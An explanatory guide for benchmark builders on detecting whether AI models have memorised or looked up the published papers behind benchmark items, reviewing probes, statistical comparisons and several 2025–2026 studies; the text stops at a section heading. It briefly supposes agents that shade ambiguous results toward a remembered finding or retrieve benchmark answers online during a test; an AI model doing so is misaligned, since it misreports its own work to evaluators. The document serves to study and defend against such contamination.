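The builder should turn off web search and start a new conversation for each paper. The model should be allowed to reason for as long as it can in the benchmark, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts a model can't otherwise recall. The exception is a completion probe, which needs a direct continuation of the text. Asking several times also helps, because a model that answers 11.3 in one attempt out of five could do the same during the test.

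### Giving only the title

For the fishing paper, the prompt could be: "Describe the research question, method and findings of 'Cold storage and household income in fishing villages'. If you don't know the paper, say so." The judge, a person or another model, then looks for correct details that nobody could guess from the title. "Incomes rose by 11.3%, but by less in villages without mains electricity" should count, but "The subsidy raised incomes" shouldn't, because most studies of this kind report a benefit.

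Adding the abstract would spoil the probe, because abstracts usually state the method and the main result, and a model could pass by rewording them. Even with the 11.3 deleted, the abstract would still reveal the study design and often the direction of the effect.

A long title can give away the answer too. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how many hints a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a new paper, and uses a title probe to exclude papers the models already know. If a title contains a colon, the probe shows only the part before it. This makes a model less likely to guess the answer from the title, but the shortened title may no longer identify the paper, so a model that would have recognised the full title can fail the probe.

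Wen and colleagues ask the model for a paper's research problem, method, technical approach and findings. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compares the answer with a summary of the paper and scores the agreement from 0 to 100. To see how the score behaves, they first tested Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers from May 2023 to August 2026. Each paper had topped the daily list of papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for papers from December, close to the model's knowledge cutoff.

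This sharp fall is good evidence that the probe measures memory. If Opus 5 were only guessing well from titles, its score should not have dropped by 35 points in a month. But these were among the most widely discussed AI papers of their time, so a benchmark builder can't infer from their average of 87.9 how well the probe would detect memory of a paper with three citations.

Wen and colleagues excluded any paper on which at least one model scored 80 or more. That threshold catches only obvious recall, and an average paper from December 2025 would have passed easily. In their final test set of 87 papers from May to September 2026, Opus 5 averaged 22.7, so a paper scoring 60 or 70 would be suspicious. A benchmark builder can set a stricter threshold by probing papers too new for the model to have seen and finding the score that only 5% of them exceed.

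The exclusion rule seems to have removed nothing from the test set, which had 87 candidates before the probe and 87 papers after it. The choice of dates had already excluded most of the papers the model might remember. However, the published recall scores are for Fable 5, while the main experiment used Fable 5.1, whose training data run to June 2026. If the scores are labelled correctly, the probe was not run on the model most likely to have seen the papers from May and June.

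Average scores also depend on how readily a model guesses. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5 on the test papers and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27.3. Astra may have memorised less of these papers, or it may decline to answer where Sol gives a plausible guess. A builder comparing models should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

*FrontierOR* used a similar probe on the source papers of its 180 optimisation tasks. Each of 12 models was given a paper's title and asked to describe the problem and the algorithm's design. A judge based on OpenAI's Codex, with access to the full paper, flagged answers containing accurate details that a model was unlikely to infer from the title. It flagged Claude Fable 5 on 103 papers (57.2%), Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 29 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 25. The other eight models were each flagged on 17 or fewer, including Qwen3-Coder-Plus, which was flagged on none.

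Fable 5 is also the best of the 12 at designing these algorithms, so some of its 103 flags may reflect good inference rather than memory. An expert who knows that a paper concerns a particular routing problem can often guess which family of methods it used, and a judge comparing that guess with the paper may read it as more specific than it was. The source papers all date from 2025 or earlier, so Fable 5 could have seen all or nearly all of them. Running the same probe on about 50 papers too new for Fable 5 to have seen would show how often the judge mistakes inference for memory.

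### Asking for a recitation

A recitation probe tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's own words. If the passage is long and distinctive, a model can rarely pass on general knowledge alone, but the probe misses a model that knows the result in other words. A model that can state the 11.3 from the fishing paper and nothing else would score almost nothing when asked to recite the introduction, even though knowing that figure is a problem for a benchmark item.

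*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks models to propose research hypotheses in narrow scientific fields. Newer models scored higher, so Mo, Zheng and colleagues used three checks, including recitation, to test whether those models had simply memorised the target papers.

As a first check, they used target papers that came out after the knowledge cutoffs of nearly all the models. As a second, they compared each model's scores with the gap between its cutoff and each paper's date. They first subtracted each model's average so that a strong model's high scores couldn't distort the result. The slopes were close to zero, at +0.007 points per year when models received a reading list and −0.012 when they searched for literature themselves.

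The flat slopes are weaker evidence against memorisation than they seem. If nearly every paper is newer than nearly every model, the slopes mostly compare papers that came out shortly after a cutoff with papers that came out long after it. Memory wouldn't produce a difference between those groups, only between papers from before and after the cutoff, and this sample contains few papers from before it.

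For the third check, Mo and colleagues prompted 21 models to recite each paper's background section and reference list. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The average score was 0.014 for the background and 0.060 for the references. On average, 91% of models responded that they didn't know the paper when prompted for its background, and 79% when prompted for its references.

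The highest overlap for reference lists, up to 0.17, came from the oldest model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which made references up. Invented references share their format with real ones, and probably some common title words, so a low but non-zero overlap isn't a sign of memory. Mo and colleagues report that models reproducing more of the target papers' references scored slightly lower on the benchmark (r = −0.32), and conclude that memorisation gave no advantage. With 21 models, a correlation of that size arises by chance about one time in six. It could also arise because weak, old models invent more references.

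A model's statement that it doesn't know a paper is useful but not conclusive, because some models decline whenever they are unsure.

### Asking which paper an anonymised task comes from

In a recognition probe, the builder gives the model the benchmark item's anonymised instruction and data and asks for the source paper's title, authors, journal and year. The test is realistic because the model sees what the agent will see. The prompt should ask for a best guess even if the model is unsure, so that the builder can compare it with the true details.

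In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) ran this probe on 54 papers. In their benchmark, agents get the original data and code and answer 221 questions about the results, such as the size of a coefficient. Three research assistants removed identifying details from the files, and Claude Code then searched for any they had missed. The agents had no web access. After answering the questions, they had to look for clues to the paper's identity and write down their best guess, or "NA" if they didn't know.

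| Detail recovered exactly | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Title | 18.5% |
| Authors | 20.4% |
| Journal | 27.8% |
| Year | 48.1% |
| All four | 11.1% |

Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered "NA" for 92.6% of authors, journals and years, and never got all four details right. Yet it answered 62.1% of the benchmark questions correctly, compared with 93.4% for Claude Code. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents rarely identified the papers and mostly got their answers by running the code. Claude Code scored 93.3% on papers from before its cutoff and 96.2% on later ones, which is consistent with this conclusion.

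Their conclusion about the benchmark as a whole is reasonable, but the recognition rate isn't negligible. Claude Code gave the exact titles of 10 of the 54 papers. An exact title is very hard to guess from code and data, so either it remembered these papers or the files still contained clues. Either way, a builder should flag these 10 and check whether the agent does better on them than on the other 44.

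An agent could recall stored results without recognising the paper they came from, though Alizadeh and colleagues also argue that such an agent should be able to name nearly every paper. The anonymised files still contained plenty of cues that could prompt recall. From the code and data alone, Codex correctly inferred 70.0% of the papers' research questions and Claude Code 73.5%.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on the 28 social-science papers from CORE-Bench, with and without identifying details. Both agents scored 100% when titles and authors were visible, but without them Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that identifying details let agents retrieve answers instead of reproducing the results.

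Part of the drop may have occurred because editing file names and paths can break code or remove useful documentation. The share of tasks Codex failed to complete rose from 0% before anonymisation to 16.7% after it, which could account for most of its 23.5-point loss. However, an agent that had been recalling answers might also fail once it had to run the code. To distinguish between these causes, a benchmark builder could replace the real names with invented ones of the same form. If scores fall just as far, the names themselves matter, and if they don't, missing information or broken files are the more likely cause.

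### Completing a partly shown text

In a completion probe, the builder shows the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. This works even if the model has never linked the text to a title. But some endings are easy to predict, so a model can complete them without remembering the text, which produces a false positive.

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often seven open models, with up to about seven billion parameters, completed benchmark problems from memory. Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words of a problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and continued the text by always choosing the most likely next token. Anand treated a continuation as a sign of memory if it matched the true ending exactly or had a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75. For comparison, Anand ran the same test on 60 problems from the 2025 and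 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems came out after all seven models, so any match on them is a false positive.

The ROUGE-L test flagged problems far more often when little text was missing. With 60% of each problem shown, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words left, but on only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Across the seven models, short endings accounted for between half and three-quarters of the flags.

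On the AIME problems, exact matching gave no false positives when Anand showed 40% or 60% of the text. At 80%, it gave false positives in 8.6% of cases, or 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the first 80%. On MATH-500, the more common cause was that the beginning of a problem made its ending predictable. Stock phrases explained only 21% of the flags there, based on a comparison with endings of similar length from other problems, while Anand had predicted 30%.

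Anand therefore compared each model with models from other families. A flag counted as specific to a model only if that model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 and the median for the other families was below 0.5. This cut the flag rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 8.0% to 1.6%. The method is useful for obscure papers, but it can miss memorisation of a famous one, because models from every family may have memorised it.

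The test can also miss contamination. Anand cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. DeepSeek built one of its R1-Distill models by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet the model-specific rate for the two R1-Distill models was at most 3.4%. The extra training may have removed the memory, or it may only have changed how the model continues a text, leaving the memory available for solving problems. Anand treats the result as consistent with missed contamination but not as proof of it.

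Anand recommends showing at most 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, preferring exact matches, and running the same test on comparable new texts. A benchmark builder using research papers has to adapt the advice on length, because a missing "11.3%" is very short but much harder to predict than "Find m+n". Abstracts from papers newer than the model can show how often it completes such figures by luck. For the main finding, one number with three significant digits may be a better test than 15 words of ordinary prose, though nobody has compared the two.

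### How many papers to probe

Builders sometimes probe a small sample and apply the result to the whole benchmark. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates research proposals against 277 machine-learning papers from 2026. Its agents can search only literature from before 1 January 2026, which limits what they can look up but not what their models may have memorised. A builder using such a set might test one model on 10 randomly chosen papers, find that it recalls none of them, and assume the same of the rest.

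If the model remembered a share p of all the papers, the chance of finding none in 10 would be (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so the true rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. For 277 papers, that means the model might remember about 70. To bring the limit below 5%, the builder would need 59 papers with no recall. Testing five models on the same 10 papers gives 50 answers, but it doesn't bring the limit for any one model below 26%.

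The calculation also assumes that the probe detects every paper the model remembers. If it detects only half of them, finding none in a sample of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 52%. A sample can show that a benchmark has a serious problem, but it can't show that the model doesn't remember the papers outside the sample. Since probing a paper takes far less work than writing and checking an item, the builder should probe every paper in the benchmark.

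### What a negative result proves

Suppose a model learned the 11.3% figure from policy briefs that never gave the paper's title. It would fail the title, recitation and recognition probes, and perhaps the completion probe, because it would not have seen the abstract's wording. But it could still enter 11.3 during the benchmark.

A builder can test whether a model remembers a finding by asking for it without mentioning the paper: "By what percentage did a cold-storage subsidy raise weekly household income in fishing villages?" Giving the agent the benchmark item without the data is closer to the real test, and is much like the no-execution baseline in *ReplicationBench*. An answer that is correct to one decimal place is strong evidence of memory, but one that only gets the direction right is not.

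Even this probe misses memories that are too weak for the model to produce the answer but strong enough for it to favour the right one from a list. To test for these, the builder can give the model the results of the three defensible analyses, 8.9, 11.3 and 12.6, and ask which one the study reported. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the result for one paper proves little. But if the model picks the published figure for 30 of 50 papers, it probably has some memory of them or a good sense of which analyses economists prefer. Repeating the test with papers newer than the model helps to separate these two explanations.

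A negative result makes it less likely that the model remembers a paper, but how much less depends on the probe. If a model remembers 20 of 100 papers, a probe that detects 60% of the remembered papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 12 remembered papers and 4 others. The model would still remember 8 of the 84 papers that pass, so the remembered share would fall from 20% to about 10%. A second probe helps only if it detects memories that the first one misses, which is a reason to combine a title probe with a question about the finding. Transcripts of the benchmark runs may show signs that the model remembers a few more papers.

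### Dropping an item, keeping it or reporting both scores

A *clean subset* is what remains of a benchmark after removing every item that a contamination check has flagged. *FrontierOR* removed each task whose source paper at least one model seemed to remember, which left 74 of the 180 tasks. Of the 106 removed tasks, 103 came from papers that Fable 5 seemed to remember, and the other 11 models together added only three. The clean subset is therefore almost the same as the set of tasks whose papers Fable 5 didn't seem to remember.

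The benchmark compares each program with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. "Good solutions" in the table below is the share of test cases in which a program's solution was valid and at most 1% worse than Gurobi's. "Good and fast" also requires the program to take no longer than Gurobi.

| Model | Papers flagged | Good solutions, all → clean | Good and fast, all → clean | Rank on good and fast, all → clean |
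|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 103 | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.39 → 0.42 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 2 → 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 0.42 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 3 → 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.22 | 4 → tied 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 5 → 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 6 → tied 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 0 | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.08 → 0.07 | 11 → 11 |

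The top two models kept their places, while Kimi K3 moved from fifth to third. Memory is unlikely to explain most of these changes. GPT-5.3-Codex lost seven points on good solutions although the judge had flagged it on only six papers, and Qwen3-Coder-Plus lost four points although it had no flags. The removed tasks seem to have been easier for some models for reasons other than memory.

Models with few flags can therefore serve as a control for Fable 5. Fable 5 found good solutions in about 62% of cases on the removed tasks and 57% on the clean ones, a gap of 5 points (figures worked back from the averages). Qwen3-Coder-Plus did so in about 16% and 9%, a gap of 7 points. If remembering the papers had helped Fable 5 much, its gap should have been clearly larger than Qwen3-Coder-Plus's. On the stricter measure, Fable 5 did worse on the removed tasks than on the clean ones.

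This is reassuring for *FrontierOR*, where a model has to write a working program and can't score by repeating a published result. It doesn't carry over to an item that accepts 11.3 as the answer. What a builder does with a flagged item should depend on what the model remembers and whether that memory is enough to score:

- If the model can give an answer that the scoring rule accepts without seeing the data, the builder should change the item so that the published answer is wrong, or drop it.
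- If the model recalls the method or recognises the study but can't give the result, the builder can keep the item and report scores with and without it.
- If the probe is prone to false alarms, as when a model completes a short and predictable ending, the builder should run a second probe before removing anything.

The builder should set these rules before looking at benchmark scores, because otherwise they could easily choose whichever subset gives the result they prefer.

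Removing an item for every model, even if only one remembers it, keeps the comparison fair because all models are tested on the same tasks. But if a probe wrongly flags 2% of papers for each of 12 models, and these errors are independent, it will remove about 21% of the items even if no model remembers anything. Removing items separately for each model keeps more of them but gives each model a different test. *FrontierOR* reports both versions for Fable 5, and they hardly differ because Fable 5's own flags determine nearly the whole clean subset.

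In a small benchmark, reporting both scores is usually better than dropping the flagged items. If probes flagged 6 of the 21 papers in the earlier example, each of the remaining 15 would be worth almost seven percentage points, and a difference between two models could easily be chance. The builder should publish the flags for each model and item so that others can recalculate the scores. The builder also has to probe each model added later. If a new model remembers papers that the earlier ones didn't, the shared clean subset shrinks, and the builder has to recalculate the older models' scores on it.

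## Comparing scores by publication date and citation count

Benchmark scores can reveal memorisation that probes miss. If a model scores higher on papers published before its training cutoff than on later ones, or higher on widely cited papers than on obscure ones, recall may be the reason. But the papers in each comparison also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

### Before and after a cutoff

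Suppose a model gets 62% of items right on papers published before its training cutoff and 48% on later papers. Recall could explain the 14-point gap, but the older items could also be easier. The older papers may come with clean data files and detailed documentation, while the newer ones may cover harder topics. Differences in difficulty can also hide contamination. If the older data files are damaged or need obsolete software, the model can lose as many marks on those items as it gains from memory.

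A second model can serve as a control if its cutoff precedes both groups of papers, because it can't remember any of them. Suppose the control scores 50% on the earlier papers and 44% on the later ones. Its 6-point gap estimates how much easier the earlier papers are, which leaves

(62 − 48) − (50 − 44) = 8 points

for the tested model. This assumes that without exposure, the tested model's score would also have fallen by 6 points. That is more plausible if the two models have similar abilities. A control that gets nearly everything wrong has little room to fall, so it would underestimate the difference between the groups.

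The remaining 8 points may also reflect legitimate knowledge. The tested model has learned from the rest of the literature up to its cutoff, which helps more with the earlier papers than with the later ones. The control lacks that background for both groups, so subtracting the control's gap doesn't remove this advantage.

Old papers may lack a suitable control because, for example, no capable language model has a training cutoff before 2015. A benchmark builder can instead use a simple statistical method with no access to the papers' results as the control.

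### How many items the comparison needs

Small benchmarks can't measure these gaps precisely. If a model scores 60% on 50 earlier items and 50% on 50 later ones, the 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is

10 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 10 ± 19

The true difference could be anywhere from −9 to 29 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the builder needs

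n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385

items on each side. *ReplicationBench* has 111 tasks in total and *BioStudyBench* has 25.

The calculation treats items as independent, but items from the same paper tend to be easy or hard together. With m items per paper and a correlation of r between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Five items per paper and a correlation of 0.2 would raise the required number from 385 to 693. Running each item several times averages out the model's own randomness, but it doesn't make up for having few papers.

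Subtracting the control's gap adds noise. With 50 items on each side, the interval around the 8-point effect in the earlier example is about 27 points either way if the two models succeed on unrelated items. If their successes correlate at 0.5, because the same items are hard for both, the interval is about 19 points either way. Even with that correlation, reliably detecting an 8-point effect would take about 600 items on each side.

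### A regression on citations, date and difficulty

A regression can use the full range of dates and citation counts instead of dividing papers into two groups. A builder could fit

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₂(1 + C) + c × T + d × D

where p is the chance that the model gets an item right, C is the paper's citation count at cutoff, T is its publication date in years, and D is a difficulty rating by people who haven't seen the model's scores. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and a sets its overall level. The other coefficients have these meanings:

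- **b** is the change in the log odds each time 1 + C doubles, among papers of the same date and difficulty. Memory would make it positive. If b is 0.1, a paper with 63 citations has e^0.6, or about 1.8, times the odds of a paper with none. That would turn a 50% chance of success into 65%.
- **c** is the change for each later year of publication, at the same citation count and difficulty. It is negative if newer papers get lower scores for reasons that the other two terms don't capture.
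- **d** is the change for each step up in difficulty. It should be negative, and a value near zero suggests that the ratings don't measure what the model finds hard.

Memorisation should make scores drop at the cutoff. A straight-line date term, like the one in AGENTIDEABENCH's regression, can miss this drop. To capture it, the builder can add a term that equals 1 for papers published after the cutoff and 0 for the rest. Older papers also tend to have more citations, which makes b and c hard to separate. If date and log citations have a correlation of −0.8, the uncertainty in b is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

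A positive b doesn't prove memorisation, because widely cited papers may be easier. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, found a way to test this using problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site. They counted how often each problem appeared in public GitHub repositories. They then modelled how the share of tests that GPT-4's code passed varied with that count and with the problem's difficulty, and allowed both relationships to change at GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021.

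At a given difficulty, GPT-4's code passed more tests on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but this relationship was statistically significant only for problems released before the cutoff. If popular problems were just easier, popularity should also have predicted success after the cutoff. However, newer problems had less time to spread on GitHub, so their popularity may have varied less, which would make a relationship harder to detect.

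This test is harder to run with citations, because papers newer than a current model need years to collect them. A benchmark builder can instead fit the same regression to the scores of a control that can't have memorised the papers. If b is 0.10 for the tested model and 0.07 for the control, most of the relationship between citations and score probably comes from highly cited papers being easier.

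### AssayBench

In a CRISPR screen, biologists disable or activate thousands of genes in cells to see which ones affect a measurable trait, such as survival under a drug. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) turns published screens into 1,920 prediction tasks. A model reads a description of the screen, without its data, and lists the 100 genes it expects to have the strongest effects. A model that remembers the published results can score by recalling the genes instead of predicting them.

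The main score gives more credit to correct genes near the top of the list, so one in first place counts in full and one in third place counts half. The score is then adjusted so that a random ranking would get 0 and a perfect one would get 1. The main test set has 334 tasks from screens published after 2021. A more recent set, LaTest, has 19 screens from five papers published between September 2025 and April 2026.

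| Method | Main test set | LaTest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | −0.046 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −0.049 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.145 | 0.091 | −0.054 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tuned prompt | 0.141 | 0.140 | −0.001 |
| Gene-frequency baseline | 0.133 | 0.089 | −0.045 |
| Neural predictor | 0.057 | 0.066 | +0.010 |

De Brouwer and colleagues point out that the language models' scores fell more than that of the neural predictor, a small network trained on pre-2021 screens, and consider this consistent with exposure to the older papers. But the gene-frequency baseline, which ranks genes by how often they had effects in pre-2021 screens of the same type, fell almost exactly as much as Gemini 3 Pro, even though it can't have memorised the results of either set. Using this baseline as the control leaves practically none of Gemini's drop to be explained by memorisation,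 while using the neural predictor leaves all of it. The neural predictor seems the worse control because its score on the main test set was already so low that it could not fall much further.

The two sets also cover different kinds of screen. Of the 19 LaTest screens, 17 measure molecular output, such as the activity of a gene, compared with 39 of the 334 in the main set. De Brouwer and colleagues note that this type seems harder to predict from general biological knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash's score also hardly dropped when it had an automatically tuned prompt, although its weights, and so anything it had memorised, were the same. LaTest draws on only five papers, so none of these differences is precise.

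De Brouwer and colleagues then ran a regression across the benchmark to see what predicted Gemini 3 Pro's score. According to Genentech's *Memorization analysis*, a web page that accompanies the benchmark, it has the form

score = a + b × (year − average year) + c × log(1 + citations) + adjustment for screen type

Gemini 3 Pro did better on older screens, but citation count explained most of this apparent effect and was itself highly significant. De Brouwer and colleagues read this as a sign of memorisation, because more text discusses the results of a highly cited screen. This interpretation is reasonable because nearly all the screens were probably public before the model's training ended, so memorisation should depend more on how often a result was repeated than on exactly when it was published.

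The rival explanation is that highly cited screens have clearer or more predictable results. They may involve well-known genes, produce stronger effects or come from more careful experiments. Later research may also have made their findings general knowledge in the field. The regression adjusts for the type of screen but not for these differences.

Two other results from *AssayBench* show that such differences could matter. The gene-frequency baseline scored nearly as well as GPT-5.4 on the main test set, so a method can score well by naming genes that often have effects. If highly cited screens contain more of those genes, citations would predict Gemini's score even without memorisation. Experimental noise also limits scores. When De Brouwer and colleagues used one run of a screen to predict a repeat, the score was only about twice Gemini 3 Pro's. If highly cited screens are less noisy,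 any good method will score higher on them.

Fitting the same regression to the gene-frequency baseline would test this directly. If citations predict the baseline's score as strongly as Gemini's, the rival explanation is probably right. If they don't predict it at all, memorisation becomes more likely. De Brouwer and colleagues report the regression only for Gemini 3 Pro, so their results can't rule out either explanation.

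The language models still had the best scores on LaTest, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. This suggests that memory doesn't explain all of their advantage. Gemini 3 Pro led the gene-frequency baseline by 0.024 on the main test set and by 0.023 on LaTest. If its lead had come mostly from remembered papers, it should have shrunk more.

De Brouwer and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters improved from one generation to the next. Because a model of fixed size has limited room for rare facts, they suggest that the newer models may understand biology better. They acknowledge that the models may still have enough room to memorise the benchmark's source data, or that newer training data may cover the literature better.

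### FIRE-Bench

*FIRE-Bench* compares agents' scores on earlier and later papers of similar difficulty. In its 30 main tasks, agents try to rediscover published findings about language models, given only a research question. The score, F1, combines the share of an agent's claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's claims that the agent found.

The researchers rated each task from 1 to 3 on how many stages the study needs, how carefully it has to rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis is. Totals of 3–4 count as easy, 5–6 as medium and 7–9 as hard. The table gives average F1, with the number of tasks in brackets, for two models running in the same agent software.

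| Model and cutoff | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 1 June 2024 | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, 30 September 2024 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Differences in task difficulty can distort this comparison. Across all difficulty levels, GPT-5 averages 44 on earlier papers and 30 on later ones, a gap of about 15 points before rounding. But a third of its earlier tasks were easy, compared with one in 12 of its later tasks. If both groups had the same mix of difficulty as the whole benchmark, the gap would be about 7 points. The same adjustment reduces o4-mini's gap from about 2 points to almost zero.

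GPT-5's remaining gap comes from the medium tasks, where it scored 21 points higher on earlier papers. The two groups contain only 7 and 6 tasks, so the 95% interval extends at least 22 points either side of that difference. When the researchers added ten tasks on computer vision and neural networks, the gap on medium tasks fell to 7 points (38.6 against 31.7).

The researchers conclude that scores are not consistently higher for papers published before the cutoff. They caution that the cutoffs are approximate, the training data is unknown and the groups are small, so the result suggests that there is no strong contamination but does not prove it. Their reading is fair, and groups this small could hide a moderate effect.

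Three of the papers also seem to be in the wrong group. Their preprints came out before June 2024, but the published task scores reproduce o4-mini's 42.1 on later easy tasks only if all three are counted as later papers. One of them, on how language models' hallucinations snowball, had been public since May 2023. Moving all three to the earlier group would widen o4-mini's gap on easy tasks from 17 to 21 points but leave only two later papers in the comparison.

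The researchers also argue that memory is of limited use in this task, because an agent still has to write code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output. This makes pure recitation less likely, but the score depends only on the final conclusion, so an agent with ambiguous results could interpret them to match a finding it remembers.

### Reconstruction

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of recent papers, with 643 from machine learning and five natural-science and medical fields. For each paper, it gives a model the titles and abstracts of the cited works published before that paper and asks for five guesses at the paper's main idea. Other models then judge whether each guess matches.

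The researchers split the papers at 22 March 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff they assigned to any of the seven models. Of the 643 papers, 407 were public by then and 236 came out later. The table shows the share of guesses that matched, averaged across the six fields.

| Model | Cutoff | Public by 22 March | Public later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | February 2026 | 14.2% | 10.6% |
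| Kimi K3 | March 2026 (inferred) | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | February 2026 (inferred) | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | December 2025 (inferred) | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | January 2026 (inferred) | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Four best models together | | 39.6% | 31.1% |

The last row shows the four best models working as a group: they propose ideas, review one another's proposals and choose five through a tournament. On the later papers, the group's scores ranged from 19.7% in machine learning to 41.6% in medicine. Its average was about 2.4 times that of the best single model, the same ratio as on the full set.

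Every model scored higher on the earlier papers, but contamination may not explain the whole gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to a control for this comparison because only 33 of the 643 papers were public by its cutoff, so at least 374 of the 407 earlier papers should be as new to it as the later ones. It still scored 2.0 points higher on the earlier group, compared with 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Subtracting Gemini's gap leaves 1.3 points for Claude and 1.6 for GPT.

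Even those small remainders depend on measuring the gap in percentage points. Gemini scored lower on the earlier papers, so the same proportional drop is fewer points for it. In relative terms, scores fell from the earlier to the later papers by 20% for Gemini, 23% for Claude and 25% for GPT, so there is little difference between the models that memorisation could explain.

None of the chemistry papers was public by Gemini's cutoff, yet Gemini matched 13.6% of the time on the earlier ones and 7.7% on the later ones. If the stated cutoff is right, memorisation can't have caused that gap, and the earlier papers must have been easier or differed in some other way. Some may have been out as preprints long before their journal versions, so their reference lists could include later works that build on the preprint and reveal its idea.

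Chen and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as a measure of memorisation, because the two groups contain different papers. They put more weight on the finding that models still found some of the ideas in papers released after the cutoff. This is good evidence that models can do the task without remembering the paper, although it doesn't show how much memory helps with older papers. The evidence is weakest for Kimi K3, whose cutoff they inferred from its release on 16 July 2026. They had collected all the papers by that date, so if the true cutoff was later than they inferred, the model could have seen some of the 236 papers.

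## Checking an agent's run for lookups and recalled answers

An agent's *transcript*, the full record of its messages, tool calls and outputs in one run, can often show how it reached a particular answer. A gap in scores between older and newer papers can suggest contamination but can't show this. A builder should read the transcript for signs that the agent recalled the answer, and for *search-time contamination*, where the agent found the answer, the target paper or the benchmark itself on the web during the test.

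### Why a rare paper is easy to look up

A low citation count makes a finding harder for a model to remember because little text repeats it, but a search engine can find the paper from a single copy. An obscure paper can even be easier to find from an item's wording than a well-known one. An agent working on the fishing item might search for "cold storage subsidy fishing villages household income" to see how other researchers adjust for the season. Few pages contain all those words, so the target paper will probably be near the top of the results. A search for "minimum wage and employment" returns thousands of competing studies.

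Obscurity does make lookups easier to block. If only four works cite the fishing paper, the builder can read all four and block the ones that give its result, which would be impractical for a paper with 2,000 citations.

### How often agents find answers online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on three public benchmarks. Users had uploaded copies of these benchmarks, with answers, to the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source retrieved for it was one of these copies.

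| Benchmark | Content | Share of questions flagged, by agent |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions in many fields | 3.4% for all three |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1.9–4.2% |

Han and colleagues summarise this as about 3% of questions. Pooling all the runs gives a lower figure, 2.1%, because SimpleQA has the most questions and the lowest rate.

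On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The rerun is a much better test because it compares the same questions with and without the leak. It also showed an effect for one agent on GPQA that had been hidden when flagged questions were compared with the rest.

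If the fall was 15 percentage points, leaks on 3.4% of questions would add about 0.5 points to the total score. That is small, although one point can change the ranking on a difficult benchmark. The check covered only one website, so the count is partial. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

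### Three kinds of leak

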